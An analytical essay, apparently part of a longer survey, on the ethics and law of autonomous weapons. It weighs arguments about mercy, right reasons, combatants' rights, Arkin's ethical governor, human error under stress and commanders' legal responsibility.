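Alex Leveringhaus, a political theorist, bases an argument on this kind of restraint in *Ethics and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). He values human agency in war because a person can always do otherwise. A soldier with a lawful target in his sights can decline to pull the trigger out of pity or doubt, or because he has had enough of killing. An autonomous weapon will fire once its conditions for firing are met, unless it malfunctions. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* similarly argues that people can choose not to kill even when they are allowed to, because they can feel mercy and compassion.

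Unpredictability can't be what makes this option valuable. Engineers could program a weapon to hold its fire at random one time in twenty, but nobody would call that mercy, because the weapon would not be responding to anything about the people it spared. Orwell held his fire because of something he saw in the man. A system that had learned from many examples of mercy might also hold its fire on a man clutching his trousers, and Leveringhaus would then have to say what was still missing. He could say that the machine did not spare the man out of pity, or for any reason at all, but that is a claim about reasons, and whether it holds depends on the right-reasons argument below.

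A soldier who can choose to spare a lawful target can also choose to shoot a prisoner, and soldiers have done both. Whether armies should want soldiers to keep this discretion depends a great deal on how often they do each.

Older weapons raise another difficulty for Leveringhaus's argument. An artillery crew shelling a wood cannot spare the man bathing in it, because they don't know he is there. They can refuse to shell the wood, but the user of an autonomous weapon can also refuse to activate it. The argument is therefore strongest when the weapon replaces someone who would have seen the target. An armed vehicle removes a real chance of mercy if it replaces a rifleman in a trench, but almost no chance if it replaces an artillery barrage. For close fighting against people, the argument remains a good one.

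### Right acts without reasons

The other argument in the 2015 article would apply even to a machine that showed as much restraint as Orwell. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Whoever decides in war whether a person lives or dies must act for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires certain mental states, such as beliefs and desires, or an ability to take some fact as counting in favour of an act.
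3. Autonomous weapons have no such states and no such ability.
4. Therefore, an autonomous weapon cannot act for the right reasons, even when it does exactly what a good soldier would do.
5. Therefore, there is a serious moral objection to letting it decide.

Just war theorists have long held that a state needs a right intention, as well as a just cause, to go to war. Purves and colleagues extend the requirement of right intention to soldiers in battle, citing Augustine, Aquinas and the contemporary philosopher Thomas Nagel. They also borrow an everyday example, in which giving Mary flowers to cheer her up is generous, but giving her the same flowers to make her boyfriend jealous is spiteful. The act is the same, but the reason for it changes its moral character.

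Purves and colleagues' main example, which Dombrovszki (2021) quotes at length in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, is a sociopathic soldier whose country is defending itself against an invasion. He joins up, perhaps because he loves following orders, and kills scores of enemy soldiers. He always follows the principles of distinction and proportionality and takes no pleasure in causing harm, but he never treats the fact that an act would hurt someone as a reason against it. In a companion example, a racist soldier kills only lawful targets but does so because he hates their race. Purves and colleagues expect readers to be uneasy about sending either man to war. They argue that anyone who is uneasy about the sociopath should be equally uneasy about a machine, because a machine does not act for moral reasons either.

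Armies already contain some sociopaths, because recruiters can't screen them all out. Purves and colleagues reply that foreseeing a few such soldiers is different from adopting a policy of sending many of them to war. An army that bought autonomous weapons would be adopting that kind of policy.

Their objection is what philosophers call pro tanto, meaning that it always counts against using the weapons but other considerations can outweigh it. They distinguish three kinds of mistake a soldier can make. He can get the facts wrong, for example by taking a camera for a gun. He can weigh the facts wrongly, which is a moral mistake. Or he can judge correctly but carry out his decision badly, by firing a moment too late or missing his target. They accept that machines might make far fewer mistakes in establishing the facts and carrying out decisions.

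Danaher illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a human soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine with no moral reasons does so 5 per cent of the time. Preferring the soldier would mean fifteen more wrong targets in every hundred. That is a lot to accept for the sake of having a killer with the right reasons, and since Purves and colleagues allow that their objection can be outweighed, they don't have to prefer the soldier in this case.

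### Are the soldier's reasons what matter?

The requirement to act for the right reasons has drawn the most criticism. Wood (2018), in *Deploying Racist Soldiers*, argues that Purves and colleagues mistake what makes a person good for what makes an act good. On this view, a racist soldier is a bad man, but his killing of a lawful target is no worse than the same act by a decent comrade. Wood still thinks soldiers' reasons should matter to armies because they affect how soldiers behave. For example, a man who hates the enemy's race is more likely to shoot prisoners when nobody is watching.

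This explains much of the unease. In real life nobody could be sure that the racist or the sociopath would keep obeying the rules, and readers may find it hard to set that worry aside for the sake of an example. The flowers are not a close parallel either. A present is partly a message, so Mary has good reason to care what the giver meant by it, but a soldier shot dead from four hundred metres receives no message. Some people will still feel that something is wrong with the sociopath's war even if he never breaks a rule, and Wood's distinction does not prove them mistaken. It does mean that Purves and colleagues need more than the reader's discomfort to support their requirement.

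Purves and Jenkins, two of the article's three authors, later acknowledged another weakness. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2020), written with Skerker, they admit that the objection "cuts both ways", because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, anyone worried about motives ought to welcome machines. In *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill* (2022), the philosopher Garry Young goes further, arguing that a weapon which cannot act for wrong reasons is preferable even to soldiers who will probably, though not certainly, act for right ones. On his view, reasons alone would favour human troops only if the troops were ideal.

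Young's conclusion depends on how one ranks killing for no reason against killing for a bad one. Someone could think that killing a man for no reason is as bad as killing him out of hatred, or that a good chance of a right reason is worth some risk of a wrong one. But Purves and colleagues have to compare machines with the soldiers that armies actually have, not just with good ones.

### The commander's reasons

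A missile has no reasons for killing anyone, and nobody thinks that this alone makes missiles wrong. The person who launches it has the reasons. Perhaps the reasons that count for an autonomous weapon are likewise those of the officer who sends it. Dombrovszki defends this view by arguing that commanders bear the responsibility for what happens in an army, so it may be enough that they give their orders with the right intention. He adds that armies want a weapon without a moral sense because it will follow directions precisely, so its likeness to the sociopath is "not a bug, but a feature". In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Michael Robillard also denies that these weapons are wrong in principle. As Skerker and colleagues describe his view, such a weapon makes no real decisions and only carries out conditional orders that human beings programmed into it.

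Lawyers have their own version of this view, in which the commander is the one who attacks. As a moral claim, it works best when the commander knows what he is attacking. An officer who sends a weapon to destroy a particular radar has a reason for destroying it. An officer who sends one to clear a trench has a reason for attacking the enemy soldiers in it, but he may have no reason that applies to a man who has just lowered his rifle. Purves and colleagues could say that this lack of a reason is what troubles them.

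But the gunners who shelled the wood had no reason specific to the bather either, and people generally accept artillery. So lacking a reason about a particular victim doesn't distinguish autonomous weapons from ordinary ones. Purves and colleagues answer that an autonomous weapon chooses whom to kill, while a shell does not. They accept the awkward consequence that their objection would apply to a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians, but not to an ordinary mine that blows up whoever treads on it. They add that the more sophisticated mine might still be better overall, because it would spare civilians.

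The right-reasons argument therefore survives the comparison with missiles only if selecting a target by computation counts as deciding to kill. Sparrow's claim in *Robots and respect* that autonomous weapons fail to respect the enemy depends on a similar assumption. He holds that fighting justly requires a relationship in which the attacker acknowledges what makes the other person a legitimate target. If a robot decides, no person stands in that relationship to the victim. But Skerker and colleagues point out, and Sparrow acknowledges, that it is doubtful a robot could come between the officer and the victim in this way unless it was a full moral agent, in which case it could acknowledge the victim itself. Jenkins and Purves had already argued, in a reply also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), that Sparrow's distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons was illusory.

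### What soldiers owe one another

Skerker and colleagues try to avoid these difficulties by starting from what permits soldiers to kill one another. They assume the moral equality of combatants, the doctrine that soldiers on both sides of a war are equally permitted to kill and equally liable to be killed, whichever side has the better cause. Many philosophers reject this doctrine, but Skerker and colleagues say that service personnel overwhelmingly accept it.

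Skerker and colleagues explain the doctrine in terms of rights that people give up to each other. Everyone has a duty to support just institutions, including those of other countries, and so gives up some rights to the people who run them. That is why a foreign police officer who follows proper procedure does not wrong a tourist by ordering her to stop. In the same way, someone who enlists gives up his right not to be a target, but only to enemy combatants who obey the rules of war, and they give up the same right to him. Each side can then fight for its country without wronging the other, and the rules protect both from pointless suffering. The soldiers need not have said or signed anything. The claim is only that we can make sense of their situation by treating them as if they had agreed.

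People can give up rights in this way only to someone who can also bear duties, which rules out small children, animals and machines. Whoever receives the permission cannot pass it on. A client who lets an accountant see her financial papers has not allowed him to send them to another firm, and an executive cannot hand a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter. An officer who releases an autonomous weapon likewise hands the killing to something his enemies never permitted to kill them. Even if the weapon hits only people he may lawfully attack, the attack violates their rights.

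Skerker and colleagues doubt that a machine could bear duties, even if a future one behaved just as a responsible person would. They argue that to understand what it means to take a life, one must know what it is to have a life that matters to oneself, with plans that can fail and a death to come. Only then can one see that other people's lives matter in the same way to those who live them. Skerker and colleagues can't conceive of a machine that fears death or enjoys living. They therefore think a machine would be worse placed to understand killing than a sociopath, who at least values his own life.

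This argument answers the objection that machines lack bad motives as well as good ones better than the right-reasons argument does. It requires only that the killer be *capable* of acting for moral reasons, so it doesn't matter how many soldiers kill from hatred. It can also distinguish autonomous weapons from missiles. A missile officer on a submarine may never see the people he kills, but he chooses the target, not the missile, and he can grapple with what he has done.

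Skerker and colleagues consider a dilemma. If an autonomous weapon is too simple to follow the moral rules of war, it is only a tool, and the person who uses it does the killing. If it is sophisticated enough to follow them, it may be a moral agent, to whom soldiers could give up their rights after all. They accept the point about simple weapons, which means an army could avoid their objection by making its weapons less sophisticated. The objection does not apply to a landmine or to the crude soldier detector that Sparrow imagined, but it does apply to a machine that reliably recognised surrender, which would wrong every soldier it shot.

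They reply that a sophisticated machine falls between a tool and a moral agent. It could follow the rules without being a moral agent, because it would make few factual mistakes and act quickly. That is plausible, but it shows only that the machine would not be a moral agent. They must also show that it would be more than a tool, because otherwise the officer who sends it still counts as the one targeting the enemy. Sensing and computing more than a landmine does would not obviously make it more than a tool, and if it is still a tool, the commander's permission covers it.

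Skerker and colleagues treat soldiers as having given up their rights partly because they benefit from the rules in return. A soldier who could choose the terms in advance might care more about being spared when he surrendered than about whether his attacker understood the value of his life. If machines killed fewer people wrongfully, he would have good reason to accept them, provided that both sides did. He could make that bargain with the people who send the machines, even if, as Skerker and colleagues would say, he can't make it with something that bears no duties.

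They don't expect to convince sceptics of their account of war, and they leave open whether the benefits of autonomous weapons could outweigh the objection. They aim to explain why so many people find the idea of death by robot repellent, though one of the three admits in a footnote that he minds it no more than death at the hands of a terrorist. On their account, a wounded volunteer cannot rationally resent the enemy infantryman who shot him, since both accepted the same risks, but he can resent an officer who sent a machine to do it. Perhaps he would, but he might feel differently if he learned that the infantryman, like the soldier in Danaher's example, was four times as likely as the machine to shoot someone he should have spared.

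## The case that machines could judge better than soldiers

Danaher invented the error rates in his example, but some people expect machines to make fewer errors than soldiers in reality too. The best-known version of this view is Ronald Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, received a three-year, $300,000 grant from the US Army's research office to study lethal robots and build a prototype, according to Communications of the ACM. He expects machines to behave better than soldiers in battle, though not perfectly. The atrocities he hopes to reduce include the killing of civilians and of people who are hors de combat.

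### A machine that can afford to wait

Arkin's main reason is that a machine doesn't have to protect itself. A soldier who comes round the bend of the trench and waits to see why the enemy has lowered his rifle may be killed. The tracked vehicle can wait, and the army could even set it to hold fire until somebody shoots at it. Waiting gives the man a few more seconds to show that he is surrendering, and if he was only shifting his grip, the army loses a vehicle rather than a soldier.

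Soldiers who kill civilians often plead that they feared for their own lives. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, would require a robot to put civilian lives above its own survival. They admit there is no guarantee that armies would build robots this way. They would also let a robot fire to defend human soldiers under attack. That exception could be large, because if a squad is following the vehicle down the trench, the soldiers behind it bear much of the risk when it waits to fire.

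Arkin also points out that a machine does not act from anger, panic or a wish for revenge. It also need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information into what they already believe. He thinks this tendency contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He adds that robots could carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that penetrates walls, and could combine information from many sources faster than a person can. A robot working in a unit with soldiers could also report any abuses it recorded, and knowing this might restrain the soldiers, although an unarmed robot could report abuses just as well.

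### The ethical governor

To show how a robot might obey the law of war, Arkin's team designed an "ethical governor". They named it after the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines running within safe limits. The governor is a piece of software that sits between the robot's control system and its weapons, and works like this:

1. The control system proposes a strike.
2. The governor converts sensor readings, maps and mission data into short statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone". The robot's perception software has already labelled the target, for example as a combatant, and attached a degree of certainty. If the certainty is below a threshold that planners set before the mission, the robot may not fire, though it could move to get a better view.
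3. The governor compares the statements with a list of prohibitions. These come from the law of war and from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force. If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the strike.
4. It then checks whether the mission's orders require an attack on this kind of target. If they do not, it blocks the strike.
5. It searches the available weapons and release points for a combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings. The harm it will accept depends on the target's military importance. If no combination meets the limit, it blocks the strike.
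6. If the strike has passed every check, the weapon fires.

The fourth step is stricter than the law, because Arkin and his colleagues wanted a robot to hold fire by default and kill only when its orders required it. But this also removes the choice that Orwell had, because the robot must attack any man who falls under its orders and under none of the prohibitions.

A human operator could stop an approved strike at once. Forcing through a strike that the governor had blocked would take two people with separate authorisation, and the system would send a report to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest it may be wiser to leave out the power to override a block, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

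The team tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario the drone finds enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery, inside the zone where it may attack. The control system proposes a strike, but the governor blocks it because one of its statements is that the target is close to a cultural landmark, which triggers the prohibition on attacking cultural property. The scenario copies a 2006 incident in which American forces reached the same decision without a governor, declining to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. In another scenario an enemy convoy is near a hospital and a block of flats. The governor finds a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spares both buildings, though the bomb may kill whoever is in a nearby taxi.

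These simulations showed that a program can apply written rules consistently to supplied facts, but they did not test whether a robot could establish those facts. The governor was given the facts that the people at the funeral were enemy fighters and that a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. It was also given a score from one to five for the target's military importance, and a table of how much civilian harm each score would justify. The researchers made up the table's values for the demonstration. In a real war, whoever filled it in would already have made the judgement that the commander faced with the ammunition truck. Arkin told Robohub, a robotics news site, that the logic does not have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases. That is true of the ban on bombing hospitals, but much less so of the rule against "excessive" civilian harm.

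### The wounded man and the helicopter

Another of the team's scenarios bears more directly on who is out of the fight. It comes from a video of an American Apache helicopter crew in Iraq who saw insurgents planting a bomb. The crew fired on three men, killing two and wounding the third. The pilot was then told to kill the wounded man, and did so before destroying the insurgents' truck. Arkin and colleagues list several possible violations of the law of war, including the killing of a prisoner.

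They used this case to test a companion program, the responsibility advisor, which briefs a person before he sends out an armed robot. The advisor checks that he has the authority and training for the mission. It then displays the mission's obligations one at a time, with related past cases, followed by any prohibitions that have changed since his training. He has to type his name to accept responsibility. One of the experimenters played an inexperienced user preparing to send a drone on a mission like the Apache's, and the program displayed the rules about prisoners. The test did not simulate a drone's decision about whether to fire on a wounded man. The researchers left it to later experiments to find out whether the advice changes what users do.

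The published design indicates what the governor would have done. Before the first burst of fire, no prohibition applies to attacking three fighters planting a bomb, and the orders presumably require it. Afterwards, two men are still and one is moving. If the control system or an officer on the radio then proposes a second burst, and the governor has a statement that the man is wounded and "neutralised", it reclassifies him as a noncombatant, blocks the strike and notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner. It would do this however many of its own side's soldiers the insurgents had killed that week. A commander who wanted the man dead would have to find a second person willing to authorise the override. That would have been better for the man on the ground than what happened.

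But he is protected only if the system registers that he is neutralised, and the governor cannot establish that without help from the perception software. If that software reports an enemy fighter crawling towards a truck, every check gives the same result as before, and the weapon fires. Somebody or something has to judge whether he is crawling away to get help or towards a weapon, and the design has a place for the answer but does not explain how to reach it. The governor automates the reasoning. Sparrow recalls that early roboticists expected reasoning and planning to be the hard part of building a robot, but found that perception was harder.

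### What American troops reported in 2006

Arkin supports his low opinion of human conduct with a survey by the US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team, which studied troops in Iraq between August and October 2006. As the Sun Journal reported, 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines filled in the questionnaire, which was anonymous. Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, explains that commanders in Iraq had asked the team to examine ethical behaviour so that they could improve training. No earlier survey in the series had done so. Some of the results that Arkin reproduces are these:

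| | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

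The US Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* confirms the first of these results. It also gives the most quoted finding, that 10 per cent of the troops reported mistreating noncombatants or damaging property unnecessarily. Seventeen per cent thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents, and more than a third would allow torture to save a comrade's life. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat people as those with low levels. Those who had lost a member of their team also reported more violations.

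From this and older evidence, Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect normal human beings to obey the law of war amid the horror of battle. The survey is good evidence that anger and abuse go together, although both may partly result from hard fighting. It is much weaker evidence about ambiguous decisions to shoot, because "mistreating" meant hitting or kicking someone or damaging property. None of the findings Arkin lists measures how often troops shot people who were surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Most concern attitudes, and a man who says in a survey that he would not report a friend may still behave well himself.

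The results also suggest less drastic remedies than replacing soldiers. More than a quarter of the soldiers and a third of the Marines did not agree that their leaders had made clear that they should not mistreat noncombatants, and leaders can correct that. The armed forces treated this as a training problem, and the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), a report to Congress, covers ways to improve battlefield ethics training.

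An older study of Vietnam veterans, which Arkin calls "staggering", found that all those who had been in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8 per cent of those in light combat had seen atrocities or taken part in murdering noncombatants. Because the figures count witnesses and killers together, they show how common atrocities were around these men but not how many of the men committed one.

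### The soldier whom critics imagine

Kevin Jon Heller is an international lawyer at the University of Copenhagen who advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court on war crimes. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he draws on psychology to argue more broadly that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well, keeps his feelings in check and does what he has decided to do. He argues that no real soldier is like that, and that combat makes people worse at all of these things.

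Heller develops the point through an example from Human Rights Watch, in which a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The group thinks a human soldier would understand the scene and a machine might not. Heller replies that much of the task is telling toy guns from real ones, which machines may do better than people. He concedes that if the toys look real and the mother shouts nothing helpful, a person would be better at recognising that the children are playing. He then supposes that the children are fifteen and the soldier is a terrified new recruit who has not slept for thirty-six hours and has recently seen a close friend die. This soldier has the ability to understand the scene but may well not use it in time.

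Heller, much like Wood, thinks surrender should be judged by how the enemy acts, but he adds an argument about perfidy. Soldiers who fake surrender usually have to expose themselves to attack, so they would have stopped trying it long ago if human enemies could generally detect it. An autonomous weapon that was sometimes deceived might therefore be no worse than a person. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands that machines detect every fake, but it does not show that machines and people detect fakes equally well, since desperate soldiers may try a trick that usually fails.

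Several of the experiments he cites concern expectation. Joshua Correll and colleagues gave people brief glimpses of Black and white men holding either guns or everyday objects, and asked them to decide quickly whether to shoot. Participants mistakenly shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. They could tell guns from other objects equally well whatever the man's race, but needed less certainty before shooting a Black man. American military cadets made similar mistakes after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. In another experiment, students holding a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands than students holding a ball.

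Other experiments concern exhaustion and stress. In a Norwegian study of severely sleep-deprived cadets, 59 per cent were willing to obey an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants. When experienced US Army Rangers and Navy SEALs went through simulated combat with little sleep, extreme weather and verbal abuse, their reasoning, memory and vigilance declined more than they would have from alcohol intoxication.

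The experiment closest to combat is *Shoot or don't shoot?* (Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans, 2012), which tested thirty-six police officers with videos of suspects who appeared suddenly and either fired a gun or surrendered unarmed. In some tests, a cannon fired small plastic bullets at the officers to make them anxious. With the cannon on, their errors nearly doubled, to almost 20 per cent, and by Heller's account they shot about one surrendering suspect in five. The officers looked at the same parts of the scene whether the cannon was on or off. Nieuwenhuys and colleagues concluded that anxious officers relied more on their expectations of threat and less on what they could see. The study was small and tested police officers in front of a screen, but it shows that fear can cause people to shoot someone who has surrendered.

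Heller doubts that training can do much about any of this. In one simulation, experienced naval officers who had to judge whether approaching aircraft were hostile showed the same biases as trainees, and American and Canadian military reviews found no reliable way to remove them. *Training with anxiety* (Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans, 2011) provides some evidence that training can help. Twenty-seven police officers took part in a shooting exercise, sometimes against an opponent who fired coloured soap cartridges at them. Officers who had practised under that pressure then shot as accurately when they were anxious as when they were not. The study did not test how well they chose whom to shoot, so it addresses only part of Heller's point.

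### A person with the same sensors

Heller describes experiments in which people often fail, but none of them tested a machine on the same task. A machine could fail more often, or fail at things people find easy. He offers little direct evidence about machines. One system sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with about 95 per cent accuracy, and a security scanner recognised certain types of weapon almost as well. Neither task is much like judging whether a man with a lowered rifle is surrendering.

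The comparison with a frightened soldier in the trench also leaves out remote operation. An army that can send an armed vehicle down the trench can have a person in a bunker watch through its cameras and decide when it fires. This operator would not fear for his life and could wait as long as an autonomous weapon could. He could use the same radar and microphones, and software like the governor could warn him before he broke a rule. Arkin and colleagues themselves say that their responsibility advisor might also work for remotely operated robots. The police experiment supports remote operation too, because the officers made about half as many errors when the cannon was off, while still making the decisions themselves. Arkin's strongest point is the benefit of not being afraid, but an army can get that benefit by moving the person out of danger and still letting him decide when to fire.

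Remote operators still make terrible mistakes. Arkin cites abuses involving Predator and Reaper drones, and worries that distance encourages "numbed killing", in which people can pretend that they are not killing human beings. Heller describes the 2021 American drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military expected a suicide attack from a particular make and model of car in the area, and although nobody in the control room was in danger, the operators discounted signs that they were watching a different car. Even the police officers who had no cannon firing at them got roughly one decision in ten wrong. Remote operation also needs a working link, which an enemy can jam.

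A machine might avoid some of the mistakes that calm people make, because it does not tire or lose concentration. But one example Heller uses counts against him. It comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. A commander is hunting three enemy officials and hears that they are in a white Jeep with a black roof. He has a drone destroy such a Jeep and kills civilians, because he has overlooked that most cars in the area fit the description. An autonomous weapon with that description as its target profile would attack the same Jeep and kill the same civilians, even though it has no emotions to distort its judgement.

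### Hatred, mercy and orders

Heller cites an estimate by the legal scholar Gregory McNeal that 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq resulted from misidentification. He uses it against people who want to keep soldiers in battle because soldiers can feel compassion. A soldier who mistakes a farmer for a fighter doesn't know there is a reason to spare him. But the estimate also weakens Arkin's argument about anger and revenge. A machine without hatred would not take revenge on a village, but if most civilian deaths come from mistakes, it matters more whether the machine identifies people better than soldiers do. Fear and anger cause some of those mistakes, so the two arguments overlap, though nobody has shown by how much.

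A machine would feel neither hatred nor mercy. Heller thinks soldiers deliberately kill civilians far more often than compassion stops them from doing so. He may be right, but he has no count of the killings that compassion prevented, and soldiers rarely report a decision not to fire. Arkin and Heller also rely on very different figures for how often soldiers hold back. Arkin repeats a claim from the Second World War that only 15 per cent of 400 American soldiers had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, though 80 per cent had had the chance. Historians have disputed that figure, and Heller cites a firing rate of about 90 per cent in Vietnam. If the older figure were even roughly right, replacing soldiers with machines would remove a great deal of restraint.

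Many massacres happen because somebody in authority wants them. Soldiers can refuse such orders, although Heller believes they obey far more often. He suggests engineers could build the basic rules of war into an autonomous weapon so that no commander could override them. That would help an army that wanted to obey the law but worried about rogue officers. A government planning a massacre would buy weapons without those rules built in, and would no longer need to find soldiers willing to do the killing.

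### How much Arkin claims

In 2010 Arkin predicted that machines would outperform soldiers in the future, "despite the current state of the art". But he called his own work very preliminary and said it was too early to tell whether it would succeed. He listed "daunting problems" that remained, including turning treaties into something a machine could use and building perception software that could tell combatants from noncombatants. He has also said it would be difficult to design software that recognised when people were wounded or holding a white flag.

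Machine vision has improved enormously since then, but this creates a problem for his design. Arkin and colleagues kept machine learning out of the governor's ethical components, except for changes to the rules that people could inspect, so that an operator could see exactly which rules the robot would follow. Modern perception software learns from examples, and people cannot check its workings in the same way. An operator could therefore read every rule about wounded men and still not know which men the robot would label as wounded.

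The claim is also limited in scope. Arkin and colleagues call their prototype a proof of concept and say that its rules do not necessarily capture everything a battlefield would require. Arkin wants robots to outperform soldiers "under comparable circumstances", which leaves open how many circumstances are comparable. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) reports an online survey that Arkin ran with a colleague among roboticists, policymakers, military personnel and the public. The respondents were mostly young, educated men who liked technology, and 66 per cent of them wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers. More than half thought it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a human life.

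## The case that the judgement stays with the commander

Arkin hoped to build a machine that would decide well, but some lawyers and philosophers think a machine doesn't decide anything. On their view, whoever launches an autonomous weapon makes the legal and moral judgement, and the weapon runs through the process that person started, much as a shell follows the path the gunner gave it. If they are right, the officer who sends the vehicle into the trench has not delegated that judgement to it, so what matters is whether he judged well. The vehicle's lack of moral reasoning would matter no more than a shell's.

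Schmitt and Thurnher, both then at the US Naval War College, set out this position in detail in *Out of the Loop* (2013). They were responding to Human Rights Watch, which had called for a ban a few months earlier in *Losing Humanity*. Wood makes a similar argument in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* and says more about why a weapon cannot itself attack anyone.

### Unlawful weapons and unlawful attacks

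Some weapons, such as biological weapons, are unlawful however people use them, even against enemy troops. Other weapons are lawful, but people can use them unlawfully, as when a soldier shoots a prisoner with a rifle. Schmitt and Thurnher think Human Rights Watch confused these two kinds of illegality when it argued that robots could not obey the rule of distinction.

Schmitt and Thurnher illustrate the difference with the Scud missiles that Iraq fired at cities during the 1991 Gulf War. The cities contained military targets, but the missiles were too inaccurate to hit them reliably, so the launches were unlawful. Iraq could lawfully have fired the same missiles at troops in open desert. They conclude that even a weapon that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier can be lawful in the right place, such as against tanks in a remote desert or in naval combat on the high seas far from shipping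 routes. Its user would have to keep it inside that area, and arguably limit how long it ran, since few places stay empty of civilians.

Wood makes the same point about rifles and grenades, which can't distinguish between people and don't have to, because the law places its duties on those who fight and not on their equipment. The wording of Additional Protocol I mostly supports him, since it requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish between civilians and combatants and prohibits indiscriminate *attacks*. But under the treaty an attack is indiscriminate if it uses a weapon that can't be directed at a specific military objective, so what a weapon can do still matters. Schmitt and Thurnher accept this, and say that an anti-personnel weapon designed for cities, where soldiers and civilians mix, is unlawful in itself unless it can tell them apart.

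The desert example deals only with civilians. A tank crew can surrender even in an empty desert, and a weapon that is lawful there because no civilians are present may still fire on the crew as they climb out.

### What the officer decides before launch

Schmitt and Thurnher do not expect machines to weigh military advantage against civilian lives any time soon. They think people will make these judgements earlier, starting when somebody programs the weapon and turns a view of what is acceptable into numbers. The program might allow one expected civilian death for an enemy tank, which they consider generally reasonable in intense fighting. It could allow more if the weapon found many tanks together, because destroying each would then be worth more.

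They would treat doubt about a person's status similarly. The program would lower its estimate that the person was a combatant if the sensors measured a body small enough to be a child's, and raise it if the person fired a gun. The weapon would not fire if the doubt exceeded a set level, which could be higher in heavy fighting than in a quiet district. As a rule of thumb, it should not fire if a reasonable human attacker with the same information would hold back.

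Schmitt and Thurnher compare these numbers to rules of engagement. They think the decisive moment comes when the commander orders the weapon into battle. He has to know what it can do and what values its programmers gave it, and then judge whether it will perform lawfully in that place on that day. If destroying a tank would not justify any civilian deaths at that stage of the war, and he can't change the setting, he should not use the weapon.

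People who make this case see time as a particular problem. When a person controls a weapon, someone can sometimes reconsider the strike until impact, but an autonomous weapon's settings usually stay as they were at launch or at the last contact with its operator. Relying on those settings generally becomes less reasonable the longer the weapon runs after that. For instance, a program based on how people usually move around a district will go wrong when their habits change over weeks or months. Other circumstances can change in a second, such as when a soldier lowers his rifle.

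### Judging people by what they could know

Under the Rendulic rule, a commander is judged on the information he reasonably had when he acted, which gives him some protection if his judgement turns out to be wrong. The rule is named after Lothar Rendulic, a German general who laid waste to the Norwegian province of Finnmark in 1944 because he expected Soviet forces to pursue his retreating army. They did not follow as he had feared. An American tribunal convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him on this charge, because he could honestly have believed at the time that the destruction was necessary. The US Army's legal handbook, which Wood quotes, applies the rule to anyone who plans, authorises or carries out a military action.

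Two people attacking the same trench can therefore have different legal duties. Wood's infantryman has a stricter duty than the pilot overhead because he can see and hear a wounded enemy. One objection is that the First Geneva Convention requires armies to search for the wounded without delay. Wood replies that the ICRC's own commentary calls it unrealistic to expect them to search actively at all times. The pilot may therefore make a second pass even though his first has probably wounded somebody. Wood concludes that a weapon is not unlawful merely because its user struggles to tell who is incapacitated.

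An officer who sends an autonomous weapon into the trench knows roughly as much about any one man in it as the pilot does. But he may have chosen to know so little, since he could have sent infantry. The law limits this choice where civilians are at risk. Schmitt and Thurnher read it as barring a commander from using an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would do the job with less harm to civilians, at no greater risk to its operator and with the same chance of success. No equivalent rule requires him to send infantry instead of aircraft to give enemy soldiers a better chance to surrender. Armies already shell trenches without being able to see who has lowered his rifle, and Wood is right that this is usually lawful.

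### A bomb or a drone

Wood tests his position on an invented case he calls Urban HQ, in which an enemy command centre stands in a city. Most of the people inside are military, but there are usually five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, and a few dozen people work in the office building next door. Wood supposes, for illustration, that destroying the command centre would justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker has two weapons.

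| | Guided bomb | Autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| How it works | Destroys the whole building | Small quadcopter with a gun; recognises combat dress with high reliability and carried weapons with medium reliability |
| Soldiers inside | Kills all of them | Expected to kill all of them |
| Civilians inside | Kills all of them, usually five to ten | Expected to kill three to five by mistake |
| Office next door | Small risk to the workers | No expected damage if the user confines it to the command centre |

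The drone kills civilians because it mistakes mops and brooms for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols, and the commander knows this before launching it. Both the drone and the bomb stay well below the limit of twenty deaths. Since the drone is expected to kill fewer civilians, Wood argues that the commander would break the law by using the bomb, unless the army had a pressing need to keep the drone for another mission.

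Many people will object that the bomb kills a cleaner because she is near a military target, whereas the drone singles her out and shoots her, which looks like exactly what the rule of distinction forbids.

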